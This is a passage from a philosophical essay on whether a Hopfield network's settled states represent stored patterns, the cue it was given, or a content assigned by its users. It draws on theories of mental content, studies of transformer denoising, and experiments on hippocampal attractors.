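This is the basis of the superposition objection. John Sutton argued in 1998 that memories are "blended, not laid down independently once and for all", and Robins uses this idea against the causal theory. The theory distinguishes remembering from relearning by the history of the trace, so each trace needs its own causal history. If all traces share the same connections, they have no separate histories. In Robins's example, a person goes to a birthday party with wine at a restaurant, and later drinks wine at a gallery opening and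 has dinner at a restaurant with colleagues. Each event changes the links between "party", "wine" and "restaurant". Even if the person later describes the party correctly, nothing in the network shows which event led them to mention the wine. Robins concludes that one can accept the causal theory or this kind of trace, but not both.

The network in this example differs from a Hopfield network in two ways. Its units stand for meaningful features, such as wine, whereas a single unit in the librarian's code need not mean anything. The influence of one party also fades as later events change the links. Under the Hebbian rule, later patterns add to the weights without erasing earlier ones, so A's contribution is still present in full after B and C arrive. Recall of A fails only when too many other contributions drown it out. The contributions are still blended, however, so the weight of 1/8 between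 units 1 and 2 does not show which patterns raised it and which lowered it.

### Taking one pattern out

One might reply that A's contribution is still separate in the sense that matters, because someone who knows A can subtract it. This destroys recall of A but leaves B and C intact. It even makes them more stable, since the field on each unit in those states grows in size from 0.625 to 0.75. In a large network of random patterns, after one pattern is subtracted, the fields in its old state come only from the other patterns. About half of the units then have fields of the wrong sign, so the state collapses. Andonovski reports that researchers have blocked single memories in animals by silencing cells that were active during learning, and De Brigard reports that they have done so by giving a drug just after recall.

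However, subtracting a pattern's contribution from the weights does not always stop the network from recalling it. Suppose the librarian stores a fourth pattern, −+++−−−+, the mixture from the previous section, as the code for another article. Subtracting its contribution restores the original weights, and the network can still settle into that vector.

Repeated storage is a more serious problem for the reply. If the librarian entered A on both Monday and Friday, the weights contain the same contribution twice. After subtracting it once, A is still a settled state, and there is no fact about whether Monday's contribution or Friday's was removed. The causal theory requires a recall to be linked to a particular episode, but the test can only show that it depends on someone having stored a certain vector, not which of several episodes with that vector it depends on.

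In reply to the objection that superposition comes in degrees, Andonovski argues that two traces can share some of their connections and still be distinct, provided the system can tell them apart. Andonovski adds that traces which share all their resources are in effect a single representation. The eight-unit network is a counterexample, because A and B use the same 28 weights but are separate settled states with separate basins.

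But the separation is between vectors, and Monday's and Friday's entries share one settled state. The designer could reserve some units for a date to make the entries different vectors. The date would then be another detail the network has to recall, and it could be wrong, whereas a file's label is supposed to fix which event the file is about even when the details are wrong.

De Brigard argues that a memory trace is a disposition, the tendency of a network of brain cells to return to the state it was in during the experience, and compares the end of recall to a Hopfield attractor. On this view, one set of weights could hold several traces, since it can produce separate tendencies to settle into A, B and C. But the eight-unit network has 14 settled states and only three stored patterns, and its tendency to settle into a mixture is as real as its tendency to settle into A. So a disposition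 can be a trace of something only if it also has the right history. Robins raises a related objection, that dispositions made up of connection strengths will blend just as the connections do.

Langland-Hassan calls a trace "monogamous" if it supports the memory of exactly one event and "promiscuous" if it supports several. Hopfield weights are promiscuous. Langland-Hassan accepts that human traces are too, and revises the causal theory to allow for this. If a trace can support memories of several events, its role in causing a memory doesn't determine which event the memory is about, so something else must, such as what the person intends to remember. Sutton and O'Brien (2022), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, also hold that distributed traces can have content and are compatible with a causal theory. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*,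 describe the original theory as committed to distinct states that carry distinct contents. A Hopfield network meets this commitment at recall, when it settles into a distinct state, but between recalls it has only the shared weights and nothing separate to carry each episode's history.

### Content from function

A settled state might still represent the article, even if it can't represent the occasion on which the librarian entered it. Function-based theories offer a way to get there. Dan Ryder (2006) introduces the idea with a map of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, that happens to fit a town in Newfoundland equally well.<br>

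Ryder argues in *On thinking of kinds* that a map represents Oconomowoc because that is the town it is supposed to match. This would also explain how a settled state can represent a stored pattern even though overlap, like resemblance, is symmetric, since only the state is supposed to match the other.

For Ruth Millikan, this job depends on the state's consumers, the processes that use it. As Ryder summarises the theory, a state represents the condition in the world that must hold for its consumers to do their work in the way that explains their past success. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from outcomes that a system produces reliably and that selection, learning or design explains. A state's content depends on which of its relations to the world, such as a correlation or a shared structure, explains how the system achieves those outcomes.

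Suppose a program reads the settled state and fetches the matching article from the shelf. It succeeds because the state corresponds to that article, so on either theory the state plausibly represents the article. The Monday on which the librarian entered the code is irrelevant. But the program also has to fetch the article the reader is asking for. In ordinary use this is the same article, so appealing to function doesn't yet favour the stored-pattern reading over the cue reading.

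Functions can also be hard to determine. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, reviews the standard example of a frog that snaps at small dark moving dots, most of which are flies. The frog's visual cells might have the function of detecting flies, dark dots or food, and its evolutionary history may not settle which. We can ask the designer of the library network whether it was meant to restore a vector or to find an article, but a network in a brain has no designer to ask.

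### Ryder and Usher on learned content

Evolution cannot have given anyone a cell for a particular article or make of car, so a function-based theory has to explain how learned states acquire functions. Ryder imagines a machine that makes a mould of whatever it comes across, shrinks the mould and casts a small model from it. If it comes across the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the result is a model of that plane, although nobody intended to model it, because the machine has the general function of copying its input and the plane was the template. If a part falls off the machine and leaves a lump on the model, the result is an inaccurate model of the plane.

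Ryder believes that the cerebral cortex is a machine of this kind, and bases the claim on a theory called SINBAD. The theory concerns pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex. Each cell has several main input branches, and each branch adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as the others do. Two branches will never match consistently if one receives signals about green balls and the other about whistles, because the two are unrelated. They can match if the signals are about beaks and feathers, because birds have both. The cell then comes to respond to birds, which Ryder calls the source of the correlation.

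A network of such cells can fill in missing information, so that a cell tuned to tigers responds to a twitching tail or a footprint. Ryder argues that natural selection favoured the mechanism for this ability, and that each cell therefore has the function of corresponding to the source that explains its success in matching. A dog seen in poor conditions may alter the connections of a cell that is tuning to cats. The cell still represents cats, because cats explain why its branches now match, while the dog only hindered the matching.

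The Hebbian rule resembles Ryder's model-making machine, since it makes settled states out of whatever patterns the designer supplies. On Ryder's approach, the settled state A would represent the template from which the designer made it. Ryder allows that a modeller can work from photographs and still produce a model of the plane, so the template could be the article, with the librarian's code serving as the photograph. This is probably the best support for the worldly version of the stored-pattern reading. However, a Hopfield network is not thereby a SINBAD network, because its weights record only how often pairs of units agree, while Ryder argues that the cortex learns from larger groups of features that go together. The mixture −+++−−−+ also has no template of its own on this approach.

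Usher accepts that SINBAD shows how cells could come to represent things, but thinks functions add nothing to the explanation. A cell that tuned to cats might have tuned to dogs with different initial connections, and been just as useful for prediction. Its predictive function therefore can't be what makes it a cat cell. Usher proposes instead that a state represents the item that can cause it and with which it shares the most mutual information, a measure of how much observing one thing tells you about another. On this view, errors are a normal result of noisy processing and don't require a malfunction.

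Usher distinguishes the two views using cells in monkeys that responded to cats during one task and, after retraining, to a different property, which Usher describes as having long legs. If history fixes content, the cells should perhaps still represent cats, but it seems more natural to say that their content has changed. The example counts less against Ryder's 2006 account, on which content depends on whatever explains a cell's current success, and that may no longer be cats. The two views disagree more sharply about a network with no history. Suppose a random fault gives a blank network exactly the weights that storing A, B and C would have produced. On Ryder's account, its settled states represent nothing because they had no templates, whereas on Usher's they could represent whatever items they come to track in use.

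By Usher's standard, an unstored state of the original eight-unit network could represent the Kramers and Wannier article, as A does. Suppose that readers enter only versions of A, B and C with one unit wrong, each equally often. The network then reaches the unstored state −+++−−−+ only from versions of A. Anyone who sees that state can be certain that the reader was asking for the Kramers and Wannier article, just as if the network had settled into A.

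The proposal also doesn't support the idea that a settled state represents the episode of storage. The librarian's entry on Monday is the same in every later run, so within that network's use it cannot share information with states that vary from run to run. The article each reader asks for does vary with those states.

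## The view that a settled state represents the cue

According to the cue reading, the settled state is about what a reader requests, not the stored pattern. One might hold this view because the state varies with the request and a program uses the state to answer the reader.

On this view, settling resembles perception. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, point out that people can easily read a paragraph in which almost every word is misspelled. They can do this only because they already know the words, but they are still reading the text on the page. Likewise, on this view, a Hopfield network uses its stored patterns to remove noise from its current input, and the settled state is its best estimate of that input without the noise. Krotov and colleagues compare the starting state to a question and the final state to the answer.

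The comparison also weakens the argument that a settled state must be about the stored pattern because storage made it stable. A state can depend on stored patterns without being about them, just as a doctor's diagnosis of measles depends on what the profession learned from earlier cases but is about today's patient.

### The cue vector and its source

The view that a settled state represents the cue is plausible only if the state represents the source of the cue vector, which here is the article the reader was asking for. If it represented the vector itself, every correction the network made to the vector would be an error. It is harder to explain why the state should represent the source.

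The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same difficulty for thoughts about dogs. When someone sees a dog, both the dog and the pattern it causes on the retina are causes of the thought, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the pattern. One answer is that dogs matter to an animal's survival and the patterns on its retina do not. A similar answer applies to the library, where the program succeeds when it fetches the article the reader wanted, however the reader typed the request.

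Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) suggests another answer. He notes that countless different sensory inputs can lead to the same belief, and that often all they share is the information they carry. This answer works less well for the eight-unit network, because the eight vectors that differ from A at one unit are also all close to A.

Even if the settled state is a best estimate, it may be an estimate of something past. *Optimal Recall from Bounded Metaplastic Synapses* derives the behaviour of a network much like a noisy Hopfield network from the rules of probability. Given enough time, the network visits each state in proportion to its probability given the evidence. It estimates a pattern stored in the past, using the cue as part of the evidence. The same calculation can be used in perception to estimate what is now in front of the observer, so a defender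 of the cue reading has to show that the network is estimating the source of the cue.

### Attention as a single update

Transformers are a clear case of a network with that task. A transformer represents each piece of text, called a token, as a vector. An attention layer computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from each token in the context. It compares the query with every key and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. If the keys and values are the context vectors, this calculation is one update of a modern Hopfield network. The query is the cue, and the context vectors are the stored patterns.

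However, the keys and values in a transformer are usually different. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to the index of a book and values to its text. A query can represent a question and the values possible answers, and then the output is not a cleaned-up version of the query. Attention can remove noise from a cue only if its output is the same kind of vector as the cue, as it is in a Hopfield network.

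Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, studied a task of this kind. Each prompt contained several hundred clean vectors drawn from one distribution, followed by another vector from the same distribution with random noise added. The network had to recover the clean version of that vector. The distribution changed from prompt to prompt. The clean vectors could lie in a flat subspace, on a sphere, or in a few clusters.

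The correct answer was a new vector that did not have to match any vector in the context, and in the subspace and sphere tasks it almost never did. Perfect recall of a stored pattern would therefore have been wrong. This favours the cue reading, because the researchers scored the output by its distance from the source of the cue.

The trained attention layers came close to the lowest possible error. Smart and colleagues derive a formula for the lowest expected squared error, which is about 5.3 in one subspace task, compared with 16 for returning the noisy vector unchanged. After training from random weights, the layers compared and averaged the context vectors almost exactly as a single Hopfield update does.

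### Why one update can beat settling

Smart and colleagues also found that repeating the update can make the estimate worse. The one-unit network with stored patterns +1 and −1 shows why. Suppose the original value was equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the cue x is this value plus bell-shaped random noise with variance 1/β. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of +1 and −1, weighted by their probabilities given the cue. This average is tanh(βx), which is what one update produces.

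| β | Cue | Probability that the original was +1 | State after one update | Settled state | Expected squared error after one update | Expected squared error once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.54 |

At β = 0.5, the network settles at 0 from every cue, so the settled state carries no information about the cue. Smart and colleagues call such an estimate "query-independent". Their example uses points on a circle, where repeated updates carry the state to a distant low point. At β = 2, the settled state depends on the cue, but the network settles close to +1 even when the cue is only weak evidence for +1. For a cue of 0.1, the settled state's expected error is above 1, the expected error of ignoring the cue and guessing 0.

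The best estimate can therefore be a blend that matches no possible original, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5. Blending is best here because the score is squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. A program that must fetch one article cannot use an average of two codes, so it does best to choose the more probable article. In the second row of the table, the settled state picks the right article 60% of the time, which is as often as the evidence allows.

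These results are good evidence that a network's output can represent the source of its cue. But the output has the lowest squared error after one update, before the network has settled. The results therefore support the cue reading of a settled state only where settling also gives a good estimate, as it does when the noise is low and the patterns are far apart.

### An input that stays on

In Hopfield's 1982 network, the cue only sets the starting state, so removing or changing the cue while the network settles would not affect the result. Seeing is different, because what a person sees depends on what continues to reach their eyes.

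Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024), in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks*, designed a network in which the input stays on. One could simply add a constant input to the field on each unit, as Hopfield did in a 1984 model, but an input that resembles several memories can then pull the settled states away from all the stored patterns. Betteti and colleagues instead let the input change the weights:

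J_ij = (1/N) × the sum, over all stored patterns, of α × (value of unit i in the pattern) × (value of unit j in the pattern).

Here each stored pattern has its own α, the dot product of that pattern with the input, which measures how well the two match. A good match strengthens the pattern's contribution to the weights. If every α is the same and greater than 1, the network behaves like a classical Hopfield network with continuous units.

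The units can take any real value. A stored pattern has its own settled state only if its α is greater than 1. If exactly one pattern has an α above 1, the network reaches that pattern or its mirror image from almost any starting state. If several do, the pattern with the largest α has the lowest energy, and the others are stable only if their α is above a second, higher threshold. If none does, every unit goes to 0, which Betteti and colleagues call a confusion state.

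In the input-driven network, the settled state depends on the input for as long as the state lasts, which strengthens the view that it represents the cue. If no memory matches the input well enough, the network does not settle into one. In simulations with noise, a classical network failed to reach a stored pattern once its input was switched off, while the input-driven network usually settled on the pattern that best matched its input.

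The settled state can also reflect how good the match is. In *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks* (Betteti, Baggio and Zampieri, 2026), each unit's output equals its value, capped at +1 and −1. The settled state is the stored pattern multiplied by the match, α, so a match of 1.5 gives values of ±1.5 and a match of 3 gives values of ±3. The outputs are ±1 in both cases, so the outputs alone do not show whether the match is fair or excellent.

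An input-driven network can also misrepresent its present input. In one simulation without noise, the network stayed in an earlier memory after the input had changed to favour another, because the earlier memory was still stable. If the first input came from a cat and the second from a dog, the network would still be in its cat state while receiving input from the dog. On the cue reading this is a mistake, even though the network has recalled a stored pattern perfectly. Adding noise helped the network move to the new memory.

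A sustained input can also come from the network itself. In the 2026 model, the network's state feeds back into its weights through a slow variable, which weakens the current memory and strengthens the next one in a fixed sequence. If the feedback gain is at least 4 and the first memory starts out strong enough, the network keeps moving from one memory to the next. With a gain of 3, its activity dies away. *Memory flows* (Betteti, Martin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to transitions along a prescribed graph of memories. The states in such a sequence are not estimates of anything currently presented to the network, so the model supports the cue reading only when the input comes from outside.

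### What the settled state loses

Even when the cue comes from outside, the classical network discards most of the information in it. In the eight-unit network, it takes eight bits to specify one of the 256 possible cues but fewer than four to specify one of the 14 settled states. One might object that a state with so little information about the cue can hardly represent it.

Dretske would reply that recognition requires this kind of loss. A program that recognises the letter A has to ignore its size, slant and colour, because passing on everything it received would not be recognition. Similarly, someone may see a red apple next to an orange and believe only that it is an apple, even though the experience also contains the colour and the surroundings. On this account, the cue is like the experience and the settled state is like the belief, so losing the reader's typing errors is part of identifying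 the article.

This answers the objection if the state is about the source, but the network also loses the difference between a clear request and a doubtful one. The cue ++−++−−− differs from both A and B at two units. In the eight-unit network, it has a 25% chance of ending in A, a 25% chance of ending in B, and a 50% chance of ending in an unstored state. If it ends in A, the final vector is the same as if the reader had typed A perfectly, so the state can still identify an article but doesn't show how much confidence the evidence justifies.

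### Whether the state can be wrong

Suppose a reader who wants article B gets units 4 and 6 of its code wrong. The cue is then ++−++−−−, and the network settles into A in one run out of four. If a settled state represents the cue, this should be a misrepresentation, because the state identifies the wrong article.

A simple causal theory does not allow this. If a state represents whatever can cause it, A represents either a request for the first article or a badly garbled request for the second. The reader did make a badly garbled request for the second, so the state is correct. Any other cause of A would also become part of what A represents, so the state could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content contains an "or", and its best-known statement is *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (Fodor, 1984).

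Dretske holds that a state's content is the information it came to carry during learning. Cash, in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, illustrates this with Diedre, who learns to recognise kangaroos from examples that include no wallabies. If a wallaby later triggers the same state, she has mistaken it for a kangaroo, because only kangaroos triggered that state during training.

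Fodor replies that a wallaby would also have triggered the state during training if Diedre had seen one, so she learned to respond to kangaroos or wallabies, even though she saw only kangaroos. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about kangaroos doesn't help, because a theory meant to explain where content comes from cannot assume the content of the teacher's intentions. Fodor also doubts that learning ends at a clear point, since children use words both correctly and incorrectly while still learning them.

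Kim Sterelny, whom Cash quotes, objects that a connection can be reliable even if it could have failed in circumstances that never arose. Otherwise no physical device would be reliable. Cash instead proposes that Diedre's state has a descriptive content that depends on her training. If she learned only to tell kangaroos from walruses, it might represent an animal that gets around by hopping on its back legs. A wallaby fits that description, so there is no mistake. This seems reasonable for Diedre, but a similar description for the network, such as "a request that resembles A", would also fit the garbled request for B. The state would again be about the vector the reader typed and not the article they wanted, which is what matters.

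Fodor's objections have less force against the library network than against Diedre. The network's learning ends when the librarian stops storing patterns. If the librarian had stored the garbled request before then, the request would have changed the weights as a new pattern rather than simply triggering A. The appeal to the teacher is harder to avoid, because the librarian decided that A would be the code for the first article.

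Usher's statistical proposal does not need a learning period, but it has to deal with frequent false alarms. Suppose that readers ask for B 100 times as often as A, and that one in ten requests for B contains the two errors above. Suppose also that every request for A has one unit wrong, so that half of them end in state A, and that requests for B without the two errors never end there. For each request for A, state A will then occur 2.5 times on average because of requests for B, and only 0.5 times because of the request for A. Five out of six occurrences of state A would be errors. Usher avoids concluding that the state represents B by comparing how likely a request for each article is to produce it. A request for A produces the state half the time, and a request for B only 2.5% of the time, so the state represents A.

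If one accepts Dretske's answer instead, the cue reading and the stored-pattern reading are no longer strict alternatives. The librarian's stored pattern determines the content of state A, the first article, while the current request determines its target, the article this reader wants. When a garbled request for B ends in A, the state still has the same content, but that content is false of its target.

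## The view that content is assigned by whoever uses the network

When a request for article B ends in state A, the result is wrong only because the librarian chose ++++−−−− as the code for a different article. Both the stored-pattern reading and the cue reading rely on that choice. Perhaps the network's settled states have no content of their own and represent whatever its users take them to represent.

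### One set of equations, several uses

The best argument for this view is that the same network can do unrelated jobs. Suppose a host has to seat eight guests at two tables and uses the eight-unit network with its weights unchanged. Each unit represents a guest, and its sign gives the guest's table. Eight times the weight between two units is a rating of how well those guests get on, from −3 to +3. Guests 1 and 8, for example, have a rating of −3. To score a whole plan, the host adds the rating of every pair who share a table and subtracts the rating of every pair who don't. The score is −8 times the network's energy, so the update rule moves a guest only if the move raises the score.

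State A puts guests 1 to 4 at one table and 5 to 8 at the other, and scores 20, the highest possible. The state −+++−−−+ scores 12. Swapping guests 1 and 8 would raise its score to 20, but moving either one alone would lower it to 10, so the network stays in that state.

The host stored nothing, so neither state is a memory. For the librarian, −+++−−−+ is a mixture of codes, but for the host it is a mediocre seating plan. The mirror image of A is a by-product that matches no article in the library, but for the host it is the same plan as A with the tables swapped. Yet every weight, field and energy is the same in both uses.

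Hopfield and David Tank used a network this way in 1985 to look for short routes through a set of cities. Each unit stood for one city in one position on the route, so ten cities took 100 units. The weights penalised long routes and routes that visited a city twice or put two cities in one position. A low point in the energy was a candidate route, though not necessarily the shortest.

Yampolskaya and Mehta describe uses in biology that have even less to do with memory.

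| Use | Units | Weights | Settled state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Signs in an article's code | Built from the stored codes | Usually an article's code |
| Seating | Guests | How well two guests get on | A plan that no single move improves |
| Routes | A city in a position | Distances and penalties | A candidate route |
| Cell development | Activity of genes | How genes regulate one another | A cell type |
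| Self-assembly | Concentrations of molecules | How strongly molecules bind | An assembled structure |

In the cell model, an embryonic cell settles into a stable pattern of gene activity as it becomes, for example, a lung cell. In the self-assembly model, molecules that stick to the wrong partners interfere with the intended structure, much as stored patterns interfere with one another. Few people would say that a lung cell's gene activity represents a lung cell, since that activity is part of what makes it a lung cell. Biologists do classify cells by measuring how much their gene activity overlaps with that of known cell types, but then it is the biologist who treats the overlap as a sign of the cell's type.

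These cases show that the dynamics alone do not determine what a settled state represents, but they leave open whether users determine it. Someone who holds a function-based theory can accept every row of the table and say that the library network differs from the cell in its history and in what its states are for. To rule that out, a defender of the user-assigned view needs an argument that history and function cannot determine the content either.

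### Egan on vehicles and content

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan offers such a reason as part of a wider theory, which she explains using a device that adds. A realisation function groups the device's physical states into vehicles, such as numerals, and an interpretation function maps each vehicle to a number. The device adds if the states mapped to two numbers cause it to enter the state mapped to their sum. In the library network, the realisation function might count any voltage above a threshold as +1 and any voltage below it as −1. The interpretation function would then map ++++−−−− to the Kramers and Wannier article.

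Egan holds that the vehicles are as real as anything else in a well-supported science, because they cause what happens next, but that their everyday contents are not part of the theory proper. The theory specifies the mathematical function the system computes, how it computes it, and how its states vary with the environment. Egan holds that this is enough to explain the system's successes and occasional failures. Talk of content is a gloss that connects the theory to the ability people wanted to explain. On this account, the weights and the facts about what readers type already explain why the right article arrives, and saying that A stands for the article makes the explanation easier to follow.

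Egan treats content as a gloss because rival theories have not singled out one content for each state. Causal theories leave open whether a state represents an object or its pattern on the retina, and function-based theories leave open what a frog's state represents when the frog snaps at a fly. Even if everyone agreed on "fly", the state's function would not rule out "attached fly parts", since a detector of those would feed the frog equally well. Egan argues that scientists settle such questions by what they want to explain. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment will choose "fly", and someone studying its visual system may prefer "small dark moving thing".

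This view does not let users assign any content they like. Egan's example is a theorist who interprets some internal states as share prices. The interpretation is justified only if the states track the market, which requires a causal connection to it. Similarly, the zoologist who takes over the library network can't make it represent animals just by saying so, because the cues also have to come from descriptions of animals.

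Egan adds that a mathematical description can stay the same when the everyday content changes. The brain may guide a hand by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, and a mariner can use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. Likewise, the librarian's network and the host's share a mathematical description, in which each moves from a starting vector to a low point in its energy.

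Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of Egan's position "uneasy bedfellows". One possible problem is that users might choose the vehicles as well as the content. A unit's voltage can vary slightly without changing sign, and only the user's interest in signs seems to make those variations irrelevant. Egan can reply that the update rule depends only on signs, whatever the user's interests. This reply works for the network because its designer built it so that small differences in voltage don't affect its updates. In a brain, it may be harder to say which differences affect later processing without first deciding which ability to explain.

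### Whether the state does representational work

William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* sets a stricter test. Ramsey counts a state as a representation only if it does a job that calls for one, as a map does when someone uses it to find the way, and not if it merely passes an effect along. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey concludes that only the structured representations assumed in the computational theory of mind pass this test, and that many of the others are closer to receptors or links in a causal chain.

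Ramsey's example of a device that passes is a toy car steered through an S-shaped tunnel by a rudder that follows a groove inside the car. The groove guides the car because its shape matches the tunnel's. Egan reports Tonneau's objection that by this standard a key represents a lock. The example also shows that the test is hard to apply to a Hopfield network. State A matches the stored pattern exactly, but a program that goes to shelf 12 when A appears does not use the match. It would work just as well if the librarian had chosen a different code for the article and linked that code to shelf 12.

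Egan rejects two of Ramsey's conditions. Ramsey wants a state's content to be relevant to what the state causes. Egan thinks this gets things backwards, since scientists choose a content because it summarizes the state's causes and effects. Ramsey also warns against theories that explain representation away by turning it into "mere causal relays". Egan replies that a successful reduction often seems to lose the thing it explains. Biochemistry, for example, accounts for life without a vital force, and nobody now counts this against it.

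Krakauer and Ramsey apply the argument to neuroscience. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey claim that researchers overstate what they gain by calling brain states representations, because describing the same states as causal mediators explains and predicts just as much. They criticize, among other things, a set of criteria that Pohl and colleagues (2026) also use. By these criteria, a state is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature, specific if little else changes the state, invariant if it stays the same when irrelevant features vary, and functional if it makes the information available to other processes.

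The library network does well on all these criteria. Suppose again that readers enter only versions of A, B and C with one unit wrong. State A then appears in half the requests for the first article and in no others, so it is sensitive and specific. Its chance of appearing is the same whichever unit is wrong, which is a form of invariance, and it is functional because the fetching program uses it. But a developing cell could also be sensitive, specific and invariant, if its gene activity depended on only one chemical signal. This supports Krakauer and Ramsey's worry that covariation is too weak a test. The cell lacks a cognitive process that uses the information. Krakauer and Ramsey likewise propose that the evidence should include how later computations use the state.

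Scientists can accept all this and still talk about representations. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, warn them not to abandon lines of research because of contested philosophical arguments. They note that the success of deep learning led many people to reconsider whether representations have to be symbolic. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that talk of representations is useful even if no special relation underlies it. Researchers worked out the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, by treating them as representing the sun and moon, which helped them see what mathematical relationships to look for. Similarly, someone who found the eight-unit network without instructions might understand it sooner by guessing that its states stood for articles. The guess would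 help even if the network had been a seating planner.

### Success and failure at a task

Shea's function-based theory gives content a larger role. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes it as using content to help explain how a system came to perform a task reliably. Suppose the fetching program starts by pairing each settled state with a random shelf, then keeps a pairing when the reader is satisfied and changes it otherwise. It eventually pairs A with shelf 12, and keeps that pairing because A usually appears when readers want the article on that shelf. On Shea's theory, this correlation gives A its content without anyone having to assign it.

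A causal mediator account can describe every step from the typed request to the shelf, but to explain why the program kept shelf 12, it must also include the correlation between A and what readers wanted. Krakauer and Ramsey could include the correlation and decline to call it content. The remaining dispute would be whether a correlation that explains success should be called content. A good reason to call it content is that it provides a standard of error. When A appears and the reader wanted something else, the program fails for a reason that the theory identifies.

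Rupert objects that cognitive science mainly explains why people behave in distinctive ways, including ways that are neither successes nor failures, rather than why they succeed or fail. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Meteorologists explain hurricanes without treating them as failures of the weather, and one could likewise explain why the eight-unit network stops at −+++−−−+ without calling that a failure. Shea concedes that much research does not aim to explain success and failure, but replies that explaining behaviour is still a central concern.

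Shea's theory conflicts less with the user-assigned view when the librarian, rather than feedback, decides where the program goes. Rupert notes that Shea accepts functions assigned by people but mostly sets them aside, because people's intentions already have content. The content of A in the original library then comes from the librarian. The two views differ on networks that acquire their functions through learning or evolution, as networks in brains do.

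### Meaning in an attractor

A bolder reply is that a settled state can have meaning without any history of success. Moisl (2022), in *Dynamical Systems Implementation of Intrinsic Sentence Meaning*, proposes that the meaning of a sentence can be an attractor. In this model, a system of interacting neural networks with feedback receives the words one after another. Moisl calls the meaning intrinsic because it does not depend on an outside observer. The proposal responds to John Searle's complaint that a computer's symbols mean something only because people interpret them.

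An attractor doesn't need an observer. The eight-unit network would stay in A even if everyone forgot the library, but a lung cell also stays a lung cell without an observer. So the fact that the state doesn't depend on observers doesn't show that its meaning is independent of them too.

Moisl's attractors not only persist but also depend on the sequence of words. A system that settled differently after "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would carry information about word order. But a system can carry information about words without carrying information about dogs. In a community that used "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, a system that received only words would settle into the same state after "the cat is asleep" as it would in ours, even though the sentence would be about a dog.

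If added networks that respond to the sight of cats helped determine where the system settles, the settled state might be about cats without an observer to interpret it. Its connection with cats would then give it meaning, and its stability would only keep it in place long enough for other processes to use it.

### Naming the consumer

Even if content is only a gloss, some questions about it may still have answers. Egan accepts that once scientists have settled on "fly" as the content of a frog's state, the frog misrepresents whenever it enters that state with no fly present. Specifying what uses a Hopfield network's state, and for what purpose, can settle that state's content in the same way.

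Suppose two programs read the library network's output. One fetches the article that the current reader wants, and the other keeps a list of the stored articles that the network can still retrieve. A reader asks for article B, but the network settles into the state for article A. For the first program, this state means that the reader asked for A, which is false. For the second, it means that the network can still retrieve A, which is true.

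## Experiments that separate the cue from the memory

Swapping the program that reads state A can change what the state means without changing the state. An experimenter can also change only the request or only the stored patterns. In an ordinary successful recall, the request and the memory lead to the same article, but these changes can make them lead to different ones.

### Three changes to the library network

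Two different requests can lead to the same settled state. Suppose one reader asks for the Kramers and Wannier article but gets unit 1 wrong, and another asks for article B but gets units 4 and 6 wrong. Both cues can end in state A. Changing only the first reader's typing error would not test this, because that reader would still be asking for the same article.

Subtracting A's contribution from the weights changes the memory while the cue stays −+++−−−−. The network then always ends in the mirror image of B or of C, instead of in A or a mixture.

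An experimenter can change the consumer by keeping state A and replacing the program that fetches articles with the one that lists what the network can still retrieve. The table shows what the settled state is about after each change.

| Change | Stored-pattern reading | Cue reading | Self reading | User-assigned view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New request, same state | The same stored article | The new request | The same vector | Whatever users decide |
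| New memories, same request | Something now in memory, if anything | The same request | The new vector | Whatever users decide |
| New consumer, same state | The same article, unless consumers fix content | The same request, unless consumers fix content | The same vector | Can change |

The update rule determines where the network settles, so predicting that supports none of the readings. They differ only over what the state is about, and the first two rows follow directly from the readings. But calling state A false of a request for B also requires a theory of content that allows for error, and the last row requires a theory of content too. A new consumer can change the content on Millikan's account, where content depends on the consumer, but not on Ryder's, where it depends on the template from which the designer made the state.

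### Maps in the hippocampus

Experiments on brains can only approximate these changes. The most relevant ones concern the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, which each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Together, these cells form a map. When the animal enters a different environment, many of them fall silent or fire in new places, which neuroscientists call remapping. In these experiments, the map corresponds to the settled state and the box the animal is in to the source of the cue.

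Signals reach the hippocampus from the entorhinal cortex. One route goes through the dentate gyrus to an area called CA3, then to CA1. CA3 cells also connect to one another, which is why theorists since David Marr in 1971 have proposed that CA3 completes partial patterns, much as a Hopfield network does. *Structure and function of the hippocampal CA3 module* (Sammons, Vezir and colleagues, 2024) used electron microscopy and recordings to show that connections between CA3 cells are several times more common than researchers had assumed.

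### Boxes between a square and a circle

Wills, Lever and colleagues (2005), in *Attractor Dynamics in the Hippocampal Representation of the Local Environment*, trained six rats in a square box and a circular one that differed in colour and texture as well as shape. The rats had six ten-minute sessions a day. On the fourth day, the researchers began replacing the circular box with one made from the same flexible wall as the square, so that only shape distinguished the two. Four rats kept separate maps for the two shapes and went on to the main test.

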